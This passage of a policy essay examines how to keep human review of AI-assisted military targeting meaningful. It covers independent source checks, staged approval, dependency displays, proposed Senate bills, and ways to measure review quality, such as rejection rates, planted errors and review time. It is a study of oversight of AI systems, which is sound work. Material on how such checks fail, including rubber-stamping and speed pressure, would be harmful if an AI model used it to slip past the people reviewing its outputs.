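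However, a source can be free of AI and still share the software's mistake. The old target database in the Minab case was not an AI system, and anyone who checked the target against it would have seen the same wrong information. A better rule would require a recent source that isn't derived from the record under review. At ten minutes a check, 1,000 targets a day would keep about seven people busy around the clock, which a large headquarters could staff.

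The Modern War Institute article by Jesse Crifasi, the retired targeting officer, supports approval in stages. He wants doctrine to name the points where a person must intervene. In the two-step plan described earlier, a commander would approve step 2 only after learning whether step 1 had worked. If a plan of 40 steps is split into five stages of eight, each stage has 28 pairs of steps, for a total of 140. The other 640 pairs run between stages, and the reviewer considers them knowing how the earlier attacks turned out. One danger is that each success makes it harder to refuse the next stage, because stopping would seem to waste the attacks already made.

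Requiring the commander to re-approve the plan after every change fails. If a program revises the plan every ten minutes and a review takes twenty, the commander would never have a version that is both approved and current. The rule has to require re-approval only when a change affects a fact the commander relied on in the earlier approval.

A display of dependencies is the only design that directly helps with the 780 pairs. It can show only the dependencies that somebody entered or the software inferred, so reviewers might do well to spend part of their time looking for missing ones. The display should also show at least one rejected plan that differs in kind from the recommended one. Fuller explanations helped reviewers in only some of the experiments described earlier.

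Just Security describes two proposals in Senate bills for handling high-risk steps. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous results to a person for review, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed's would class AI capabilities by how much human judgement they need. The conditions in which software is used can be as good a guide to risk as its reported confidence. In early tests, Maven correctly identified 60% of tanks, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell to 30% in snow. Those figures are old, but a rule that sent every identification made in snow to an analyst would have been simple and useful. Neither a confidence rule nor a conditions rule would catch an error when the software reports high confidence but relies on an outdated record.

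Governments could also set a minimum review time for the riskiest strikes. This would be easy to enforce, but an officer could comply by waiting without reviewing the plan. The United States would probably resist. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that US representatives at UN talks on autonomous weapons in March 2026 declined to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain operations.

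An officer can stop a strike only if he is awake, informed and able to reach the crews. The intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target got his last warning through only when the aircraft was on its way. Stopping only part of a linked plan can also be dangerous. If someone halts the jamming aircraft and the bombers fly on, the bombers lose their protection, so planners need to work out beforehand where each sequence can safely pause. Adam Schiff's Senate bill would require that operators be able to disable a system, which is a necessary start.

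The same bill would require systems to distinguish human actions from machine ones. If audit records included this distinction, investigators could see whether the commander or the program had moved a strike from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. Reading the records afterward does little for the people who were attacked, but it can reveal recurring problems, such as a database that has caused four errors in a year. However, the Pentagon has cut the staff most likely to read these records.

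None of the Senate bills fully defines meaningful human control, and Just Security notes that they leave open how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill goes further in one respect, by requiring the Pentagon to write rules for AI that materially influences decisions on the use of force, including systems for planning and for choosing weapons. Directive 3000.09 probably leaves these systems out. Clark calls the requirement a "big change". William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, also favours congressional oversight, but worries that restrictions will stay in place after the technology has improved.

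### Signs of meaningful review

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. Outsiders can't observe a commander's judgement, but a headquarters could measure several things that should correlate with it.

The rejection rate is the easiest measure to collect. If officers approve 10,000 proposals in a row, either the software is very good or nobody is checking, and the rate doesn't show which. A higher rate can also mislead. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are wrong. A careful officer who rejects those ten has a rejection rate of 1%, but so does a careless officer who rejects ten at random and will usually miss all the wrong ones. Analysts who filter the targets earlier will also lower the commander's rate. To tell whether the review is careful, an inspector would need independent experts to re-examine a sample of both the approved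 and the rejected proposals.

Planted errors give a more direct answer, because the headquarters knows where they are. If it adds ten faulty proposals to every 1,000 and officers find six of them, the catch rate is 60%. In a strike plan, some of the planted faults should be in the order or timing of the strikes, with every target genuine. But officers may learn to recognise the planted errors, or may catch only the kinds of fault that the testers thought of. Planting errors in a live operation is also dangerous, because an error that isn't withdrawn could cause a real attack. Exercises are safer, but reviewers know they are being watched and may be more careful than usual.

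The time officers spend reviewing a target matters mainly in relation to the risk. If they spend the same 20 seconds on a radar in the desert and on a headquarters beside a hospital, they probably aren't weighing the risk. An average doesn't show how they divided their time. A mean of five minutes per target could come from 900 targets at 20 seconds each and 100 at 47 minutes each, which might mean that the officers sorted the targets sensibly or that they neglected the 900. A long time on screen could also mean that the officer was on the telephone, struggling with a bad display, or reading the software's justification without comparing it with anything.

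Taking time to review a plan can also conflict with how a headquarters measures success. According to Crifasi, one lesson of recent research is that time is the most compelling measure of how well AI performs in targeting. A commander judged by the speed of the whole process has a reason to treat review as wasted time, and officers under that commander will learn to approve plans faster.

Shortly after a commander approves a whole plan, an examiner could ask them which step the rest of the plan relies on and what would justify calling off a later one. Wrong answers would suggest that the review was inadequate, but right answers would be weaker evidence that it was adequate, because a commander could repeat them from a good briefing without exercising any judgement.

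The errors that matter in the end are those that get through review. Elissa Slotkin's Senate bill would require evidence that AI systems for the use of force make errors no more often than trained human operators do. That is a sensible minimum, but an error rate doesn't show how many errors occur. A program with half the error rate of a human staff and ten times the output will make five times as many errors. Headquarters would also need to count the wrong strikes, and it can count only those that somebody investigates.
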